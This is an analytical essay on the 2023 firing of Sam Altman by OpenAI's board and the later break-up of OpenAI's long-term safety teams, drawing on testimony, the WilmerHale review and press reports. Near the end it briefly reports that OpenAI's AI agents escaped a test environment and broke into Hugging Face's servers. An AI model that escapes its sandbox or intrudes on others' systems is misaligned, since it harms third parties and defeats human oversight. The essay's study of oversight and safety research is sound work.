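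In its announcement, the board did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, only that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). Because the board was responsible for a mission concerned with AGI, many people guessed that the subject was AI risk. Others suspected it was money. On the day of the firing, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that there was early talk of a split between OpenAI's profit-seeking and nonprofit sides.

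Two executives soon denied that safety was the cause. On Saturday 18 November Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive that Sunday, wrote on X that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have taken the job if the board had opposed selling OpenAI's models.

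Neither Lightcap nor Shear had voted on the dismissal. Lightcap signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and Bloomberg reported on 21 November that Shear planned to resign unless the directors explained their reasons to him in writing. Shear may have known more about which reasons the directors denied than about their actual reasons.

Toner's statement is better evidence because she did vote. When she left the board at the end of November, she wrote on X that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She may have wanted to calm the staff or avoid a lawsuit, but her statement is consistent with what she and other directors later said under oath.

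A dispute about supervision could still involve safety. If Altman misinformed the outside directors about which models had gone through review, they could not oversee the reviews properly, even if the models were harmless.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board, run by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

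According to the summary, worries about "product safety or security" did not prompt the old board to act, and neither did the speed of development, the state of OpenAI's finances or anything the company had told investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust and a breakdown in the relationship between Altman and the board.

That list does not include statements to the board itself. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", so the lawyers accepted that the directors had acted because they thought Altman lacked candour. The summary does not specify which statements the directors distrusted or whether those statements were false.

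"Product safety" would ordinarily mean whether a product could hurt someone. A director could believe that a model is harmless but that the chief executive lied about whether it needed a safety review. She would have no concern about product safety in that sense, but would have good reason to distrust his reports on safety. WilmerHale's finding is therefore strong evidence against a dispute over whether a product was dangerous, but much weaker evidence against a dispute over whether Altman reported honestly on safety.

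WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him. The firm also found that firing him was within their broad discretion. It did criticise them for acting hurriedly, without notice to the people whose support they needed, without a full inquiry, and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

Taylor was blunter than the summary. OODA Loop (2024) quotes him telling reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". In May 2024, after Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI in *The Economist*, he and Summers replied there that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman. Their reply is about whether the firing was justified, whereas the summary's sentence is about what motivated it.

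WilmerHale had better access than any journalist, so its account of the motive deserves considerable weight. But OpenAI never published a written report, and the summary describes no incident and quotes no witness. The committee that hired the firm was also part of a board that existed because Altman had returned, and that had to work with him. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers' independence, but he felt too removed from the review to judge its integrity.

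### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

Most of the sworn evidence about the firing comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which both sides stood to gain from a particular account of it. Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He alleged that Altman "stole a charity", as quoted in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). His case would have been stronger if the directors had fired Altman for evading safety reviews and then lost their seats for doing so.

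Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to damage a rival and argued that Musk had accepted a profit-seeking OpenAI when he expected to control it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted his children to inherit that control.

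OpenAI's defence was easier if the firing looked like a mistake by inexperienced directors who relied on gossip. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy spent much of her time with Sutskever establishing that he had not checked the stories in his memo.

The witnesses had interests as well. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Sutskever also still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so criticising Altman went against some of his own interests. Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending their much-criticised decision to fire Altman. Zilis, who left the board before the firing, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

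The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept most discussion of dangerous AI out of the trial. When Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, she barred him from discussing catastrophe or extinction. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". Jurors would therefore have heard little about dangerous models even if the directors had worried about them, so the lack of such evidence at the trial is a weaker reason to doubt a safety motive than it would be in an open inquiry.

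The verdict did not address the board's motives, because Musk lost for suing too late. A victory for him would have settled only whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their obligations to the charity, which they could have done regardless of the directors' motives in November 2023. An appeal would first have to address the filing deadline.

### What the directors said

Toner gave her fullest public explanation of the firing in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes several times, and that the directors therefore could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

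By then the break-up of the Superalignment team and the dispute over exit agreements had drawn wide press attention to safety at OpenAI. That may have encouraged Toner to stress the subject, but she didn't invent the complaint, because Sutskever had included a disputed safety review in his memo before the firing.

In her deposition, Toner put less emphasis on safety. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that there was no single cause and pointed to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Lopatto (2026), she also called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This suggests she thought the safety reviews were poor but improving, which would be an odd reason to dismiss a chief executive that autumn.

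McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), which were resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had brought to the directors. She blamed Altman's behaviour for a series of crises and described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty.

McCauley also explained why this mattered more at OpenAI than it might elsewhere. The directors increasingly doubted that the charity was supervising the business, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to "get a lot higher". She was worried about models that OpenAI had not yet built. If the directors could not rely on Altman's word about GPT-4, they would be in a worse position when he reported on a more powerful model.

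### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever's memos are the best evidence of what information the directors had before they voted, because he wrote them without knowing how the firing would turn out. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the memos in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, drew on their article to describe seventy pages of Slack messages meant to show why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he wrote a 52-page memo on Altman and a separate one on Brockman. The Brockman memo probably accounts for most of the difference between 52 and seventy pages.

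The article also drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, according to Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the two sets of papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew says the article argues that OpenAI systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety. Even if it did, that would not show that the directors fired Altman for it. Amodei had left almost three years earlier, so his notes are better evidence about OpenAI's earlier quarrels than about the 2023 vote.

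On the first page of the memo on Altman, Sutskever accused him of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most of the examples that came up in the deposition were about management:

- Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman once ran, had pushed him out for causing chaos and pitting people against each other. Murati had told him this, and her source was a conversation with Lightcap.
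- He accused Altman of telling him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- He described "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback.

Sutskever also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing conditions set by Amodei, who later led the group that left to found Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that these conditions seemed unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, so he does not appear to have been siding with Amodei over safety.

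One section, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", did concern safety procedures. The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, and Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer.

Sutskever connected his management complaints to safety when he testified in May 2026, saying Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. He could believe this without thinking any existing model was dangerous, because a company whose leaders deceive each other may handle a dangerous model badly when it eventually builds one.

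The memo is weak evidence of what Altman did because so much of it came from Murati. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" her, and he later concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo is still good evidence of what Sutskever believed when he voted.

### The disputed safety reviews

The best-known accusations about safety procedures involve separate events, which people often run together.

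In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo helped make this public by describing it to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had mixed in results from an early version and that the safety board had approved the test only afterwards.

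OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test by accident, according to the journalist Keach Hagey, who reconstructed the firing for *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up. Microsoft ran the test, so the missed review was at least partly its responsibility. The directors' complaint about Altman was that he had not told them.

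Hagey also described a board meeting in the same period at which Altman said the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Of the known incidents, this fits her 2024 complaint most closely, because Altman made a specific statement to the directors about a formal safety process. He could have been careless or misinformed, but a director who had caught one such error would have reason to check his other statements.

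The accusation about lawyers came later and concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". According to Hagey, Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

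This is the best-supported of the accusations because Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her. Sutskever's memo adds little support because he was repeating her account and never spoke to Kwon. When Eddy questioned him, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the larger claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on charities, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. By that reasoning, a false statement about a review can matter even when nobody fears the model. But Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, was answering a hypothetical question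 and had no knowledge of what happened. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but it does not prove that the model was released without a safety review.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a weaker case. Toner said the directors learned about it on Twitter. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in *The Economist* that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If so, the release probably added little immediate danger. A board might still expect to hear about it, and ChatGPT's commercial success later made the omission look worse than it could have at the time.

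### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Toner and two colleagues about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. The paper contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which had put pressure on competitors to hurry, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude. It argued that Anthropic had accepted a commercial cost to show its commitment to safety.

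Altman objected to Toner, a director, publicly criticising the company while American regulators were investigating it. She said in 2024 that he then lied to other board members to try to push her out. When he rejoined the board in March 2024, Altman said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, but that he should have handled the situation with "more grace and care". He apologised for how he had handled it but did not say he had lied.

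The paper was about safety, but people at OpenAI argued about a director's duty of loyalty and then about Altman's tactics. Sutskever agreed with Altman about the duty of loyalty. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had, at least at one point, supported removing Toner from the board. Weeks later he voted with her to fire Altman. His position suggests that the dispute over the paper did not divide OpenAI between people who cared about safety and people who did not.

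The quarrel probably made the outside directors quicker to act. If Altman had removed Toner, the board would have had five members, including him and Brockman, and a majority against him would have needed all three of the others. The quarrel also gave the outside directors a fresh example of the behaviour Sutskever and Murati were describing.

### Murati's and Altman's accounts

Murati did not describe the firing as being about safety, although her testimony about the safety board is often quoted as proof that it was. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She called her criticism "completely management related", according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

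To Murati, then, the statement about the lawyers was another case of a manager misleading his executives. Toner or McCauley could hear the same story and worry about whether the board could oversee safety. All three could be describing the event accurately, so we can't tell from the event alone what kind of dispute led to the firing.

Murati's view carries weight because she supplied most of the screenshots Sutskever relied on, but she had no vote and wanted Altman to stay. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns advanced worries the board already had. The directors therefore did not simply adopt Murati's complaints along with her reasons for making them.

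Murati's account of her role also seems to conflict with Sutskever's. She denied a *New York Times* report that she had complained to the board about Altman's management before the firing (Fortune, 2024). At the trial, Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters. Both statements could be true if she never took her complaints to the full board. But if she helped start the effort to remove Altman and then worked to reverse it, she would still have reason to play down her part.

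Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He had an interest in saying so, since Musk's lawyers were using Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility and wanted the court to remove him. His strongest defence against the particular accusations, provided by WilmerHale and Eddy, is that the directors did not make a full inquiry and never asked him to explain. Some of the stories might have looked different if they had.

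### Q*

On 22 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced that Altman would return, Reuters reported another explanation for his firing. Two unnamed sources said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. The researchers thought that solving even such simple problems promised much better reasoning.

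If the directors fired Altman because of such a warning, the firing was a dispute about danger. The theory spread quickly, partly because people thought Altman had hinted at the discovery. The day before he was fired, he told an audience that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance".

Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one item in a longer list of grievances. The same day, a person familiar with the matter told *The Verge* that the board had never received such a letter and that the company's research progress had played no part in the firing. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, so they do little to settle the question by themselves.

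Later evidence counts heavily against the theory that the board fired Altman over safety. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety and the pace of development as reasons for the firing. Toner denied wanting to slow the company's work. Sutskever, the director best able to judge a research breakthrough, had been thinking about removing Altman since at least 2022, and his written complaints were about lying and mismanagement.

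Q* was a real project. Altman told *The Verge* that the reports were an "unfortunate leak." Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September, the company released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The early results may well have excited or alarmed researchers in 2023, but there is no good evidence that their alarm led any director to vote against Altman.

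### How much safety counted

The firing was probably not a dispute about danger, because none of the directors' known complaints concerns an alarming test result or an attempt to delay a release. The judge limited what could come out at the trial, but Toner has spoken freely and at length outside court, and she too talked about missing and inaccurate information. Some directors might still have kept fears about a model to themselves.

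There is also little sign of a dispute about resources. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power four months before the firing. Sutskever had more reason than any other director to complain if OpenAI broke that promise. But computing power does not come up in the public part of his deposition, and Toner and McCauley did not give it as a reason for the firing. The directors did care about release procedures, but their main objection was that Altman had misled people about whether OpenAI was following them.

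The evidence that the firing was a dispute about trust is strong. Three of the four directors who voted to fire Altman have said under oath that they distrusted him, Sutskever's memo shows that he já did so before the vote, and the lawyers hired by the next board also concluded that trust had broken down. The evidence that this distrust extended to what Altman said about safety is moderate. It rests on Toner's account, Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, the section of Sutskever's memo that repeats Murati's story, and Hagey's reporting on the earlier incidents.

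It is harder to say whether the directors would have fired Altman without the safety incidents. Toner and McCauley valued honest reporting partly because they expected OpenAI to build much more dangerous systems, and they might have tolerated the same behaviour at a company that made something else. But Sutskever complained mostly about how Altman treated his executives, and he would probably have voted the same way if nobody had raised GPT-4 Turbo. The dismissal needed all four votes, so the outside directors could not have removed Altman over safety if Sutskever had not objected to his management.

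## Why did OpenAI's long-term safety teams break up?

OpenAI's long-term safety teams broke up after they lost arguments over computing power and priorities and their leaders left. The company dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and the AGI Readiness team that October, when Miles Brundage left. OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams and said the work would continue there. Some of it did, but research on controlling AI much smarter than people probably shrank in 2024.

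### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, recruited from the existing alignment team and elsewhere in the company. Their subject was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. OpenAI thought it could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

Developers at the time aligned their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI expected that people would not be able to do this for AI much smarter than they are, so it concluded that its methods would eventually fail.

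The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use a lot of computing power to have it do much of the remaining research. First, the team had to make sure this AI was aligned. AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. Other programs would search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the neural network. The researchers would also train some misaligned models on purpose, to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. The search inside the network resembles Kokotajlo's forecast that worried researchers would start to automate interpretability in 2023.

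OpenAI gave the team four years, until July 2027, to solve the main technical problems. To succeed, the team would need evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. The company called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success.

The team lasted ten months. In its best-known experiments, published in December 2023, a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, who would one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

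### What 20% could mean

In the announcement, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said this would happen "over the next four years", but it gave no schedule. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year followed by a large final allocation.

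These readings of the wording produce very different amounts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
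| 5% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all capacity, including later growth | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives 15 times as much compute as the least generous. People often describe the promise in the most generous way, even though OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" excludes chips bought later. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, for example, calls it a pledge of "20% of the company's compute".

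The first column matters most because the team lasted less than a year. OpenAI could have given the team 1 unit or 20 in that time and claimed to be on schedule.

It was also unclear which teams would receive the computing power. OpenAI promised it for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The Superalignment team was the company's main bet in basic research, but OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted some other teams' work towards the 20%.

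### Was the promise kept?

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team instead got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions.

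In April 2026, *The New Yorker* put the team's share of computing capacity at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is too little for either reading in which the team receives equal amounts each year. Even if capacity had already doubled, 2% of it would be 4 units in the example above, and the 5%-a-year reading requires 5.

Such a share would technically fit the reading with a large final allocation. But OpenAI dissolved the team more than three years before the deadline, so the team could never receive that allocation. The company could still have spent the computing power on superintelligence research elsewhere. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

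The refusals also make it hard to believe that managers were only saving the team's share for later. Chips were scarce, so other teams presumably also wanted more than they got, but OpenAI's public promise should have given this team some priority. Aschenbrenner, a former member, said in June 2024 that the promise had persuaded many people to join and that OpenAI broke it. The company had dismissed him by then, so he had reason to be critical. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their stakes in the company. But they agreed with one another and with Leike, and there is strong evidence that the team got far less than it had been led to expect.

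Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board fired Altman. Another said it had troubled the team from the start, which is consistent with it worsening later. Sutskever did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement and had no further role in directing the team, and the sources thought nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments over chips. The firing therefore probably hastened the team's end, although no director is known to have voted to fire Altman because of a shortage of computing power.

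The sides in this dispute differed from those in the board crisis, however. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, helped decide to refuse the team's requests.

### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever did not complain about safety when he announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. He planned to work on something that mattered to him personally.

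It is hard to know how much of this he meant, because six months earlier he had voted to fire Altman for what he considered a pattern of lying. He also still held a stake in OpenAI, and people tend to be polite when they leave a job. But he never publicly gave the team's treatment as his reason for leaving, so his departure is poor evidence of a protest over safety.

Leike resigned the same week and explained why on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, he also described fighting with OpenAI's leaders over core values. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI* summarised a further complaint that the company was neglecting the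 safety of its next generation of models.

Leike disagreed with OpenAI about resources, procedures, and how soon it should prepare for more capable AI. He did not say that any existing model was too dangerous to release, and he did not tell colleagues to quit. He ended by asking them to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're building" and said he was counting on them to change the culture. Goldman (2024) reported the quotation in slightly different words.

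OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models.

OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, the company had started to break up the team before the team's leaders resigned, and their resignations may have been partly a response to the reorganisation rather than the reason for it.

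### OpenAI's reply and the new committee

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X that weekend, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described a close cycle of building, testing and learning from the results, with "harmony of safety and capabilities".

Zvi thought there was nothing new in the reply. Kahn saw a shift in it from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development. Kahn's reading seems better, and it points to a real disagreement. Altman and Brockman expected to learn how to make advanced AI safe by studying each model as it came. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it thought existing methods would stop working once AI became much smarter than people, and someone should look for new ones before then. A company could reasonably do both kinds of work,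 but they compete for the same chips and researchers.

Later in May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its leaders, to make recommendations on important safety decisions across all its projects. The committee had a different job from the Superalignment team, although Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one. It could advise OpenAI on whether the company's safeguards were good enough, but a committee of directors and managers could not take over the Superalignment team's research, which aimed to invent new safeguards.

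### Dismissals and other departures

Not everyone who worked on safety resigned in protest. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month before it dissolved his team, and accused him of leaking information.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. By his account, he sent the memo to some of the directors after a serious security incident, and managers gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it had fired him instead of warning him again.

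OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising security concerns, including with the board, and disputed his description of its security. Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether it contained confidential information and whether the memo influenced the decision to fire him. Settling either point would require the document and the company's internal records.

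Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, about three months after taking over the Superalignment team's area of research. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself. He also said that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research. Like Sutskever, he may have been tactful. Whatever his motive, his departure left the work without the leader OpenAI had just chosen for it.

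### The AGI Readiness team

The AGI Readiness team worked on policy and on what Campbell, one of its members, called "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control most of the best AI.

Brundage, who led this work as a senior adviser, announced his departure in October 2024. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) quotes him as thinking his research would be "more impactful externally". He wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He accepted that a company may place some limits on what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too tight for him.

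Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being ready now is different from being on course to be ready in time. People widely quoted his statement as an accusation, but his reasons for leaving concerned his own work and its limits, and he accused nobody of lying or of releasing a dangerous model.

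He also announced that OpenAI was dissolving the team and moving its members elsewhere. Testifying for Musk's side in May 2026, Campbell said that OpenAI let the members look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she cared about, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would find it "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done".

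The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. But news reports from May 2024 show that the Superalignment team had ended by May 17, five months before Brundage left. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have compressed her answer. The error doesn't affect her account of her own team, which she saw at first hand.

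OpenAI's lawyer asked her whether developing AI required enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission might not. Someone who thought the mission required OpenAI to build AGI first would disagree and see the company's commercial growth as a way to pay for the mission.

### Did half the AGI safety staff leave?

The claim that OpenAI lost about half its AGI safety staff comes from Kokotajlo. In August 2024, he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, a loss of about 47%.

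Goldman listed ten of those who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. The list confirms that many researchers left within a few months, but it does not confirm Kokotajlo's total of 30, which depends on whom he counted. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it in May, so he must have left out either some of its members or many people on other teams whose work touched on AGI.

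Kokotajlo had himself resigned in April because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. By August he was campaigning for stronger regulation of companies like OpenAI. He no longer had access to its staff lists, but he knew the people involved. He told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone's motives and that the departures were not coordinated. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up".

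He suspected that most of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about AGI risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published. Two months later, Brundage also complained about publishing limits, which gives this account some support. Schulman's statement suggests that not all 14 departures were protests.

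After the article first appeared, OpenAI sent Goldman a statement saying it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. OpenAI did not deny Kokotajlo's count or offer another. That doesn't prove he was right, but only OpenAI had exact figures, and it had good reason to publish them if they were much better.

"Nearly half" is therefore a reasonable estimate by an informed critic. It covers a small group defined by its interest in AGI, while other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of existing products. AI researchers also change jobs often, and without the departure rate for the rest of OpenAI's research staff, nobody can tell how unusual these losses were.

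### Reorganisations since 2024

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, in September 2024 and dissolved it in early 2026. The team resembled the Superalignment team mostly in name, though many accounts call it that team's successor. It had seven employees and was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

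*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own, more technical description of the team's purpose, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team's seven members could have done some of that work, but nobody promised them a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI called disbanding the team a routine reorganisation and gave all seven other jobs. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

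That month OpenAI also placed its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him, initially as interim head. In a memo that WIRED obtained, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases.

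The reorganisation came just after OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the newspaper had described much the same division of duties. OpenAI and the newspaper disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI self-improvement.

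Several other senior people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and executives in sales and operations were leaving too, so the safety departures from these months are weak evidence of a dispute over safety.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote on X that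 OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, gave a more detailed defence. They said the rules for the investigation were still being written while it was under way. By their account, Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies, and Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access she had already asked the company to remove, then reported it within minutes. They also denied being the source of a recent leak to the press.

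As with Aschenbrenner, the two sides disagree about what an employee could properly share with outside experts. OpenAI has not published enough about the three cases for outsiders to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

### Spreading safety work or reducing it?

OpenAI has defended these changes with versions of the same argument, that safety researchers have more influence when they work alongside the people who build the models. Those people may never read the warnings a separate team writes. A company can also close a team without reducing its work, if the members continue it elsewhere. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024) took OpenAI's argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

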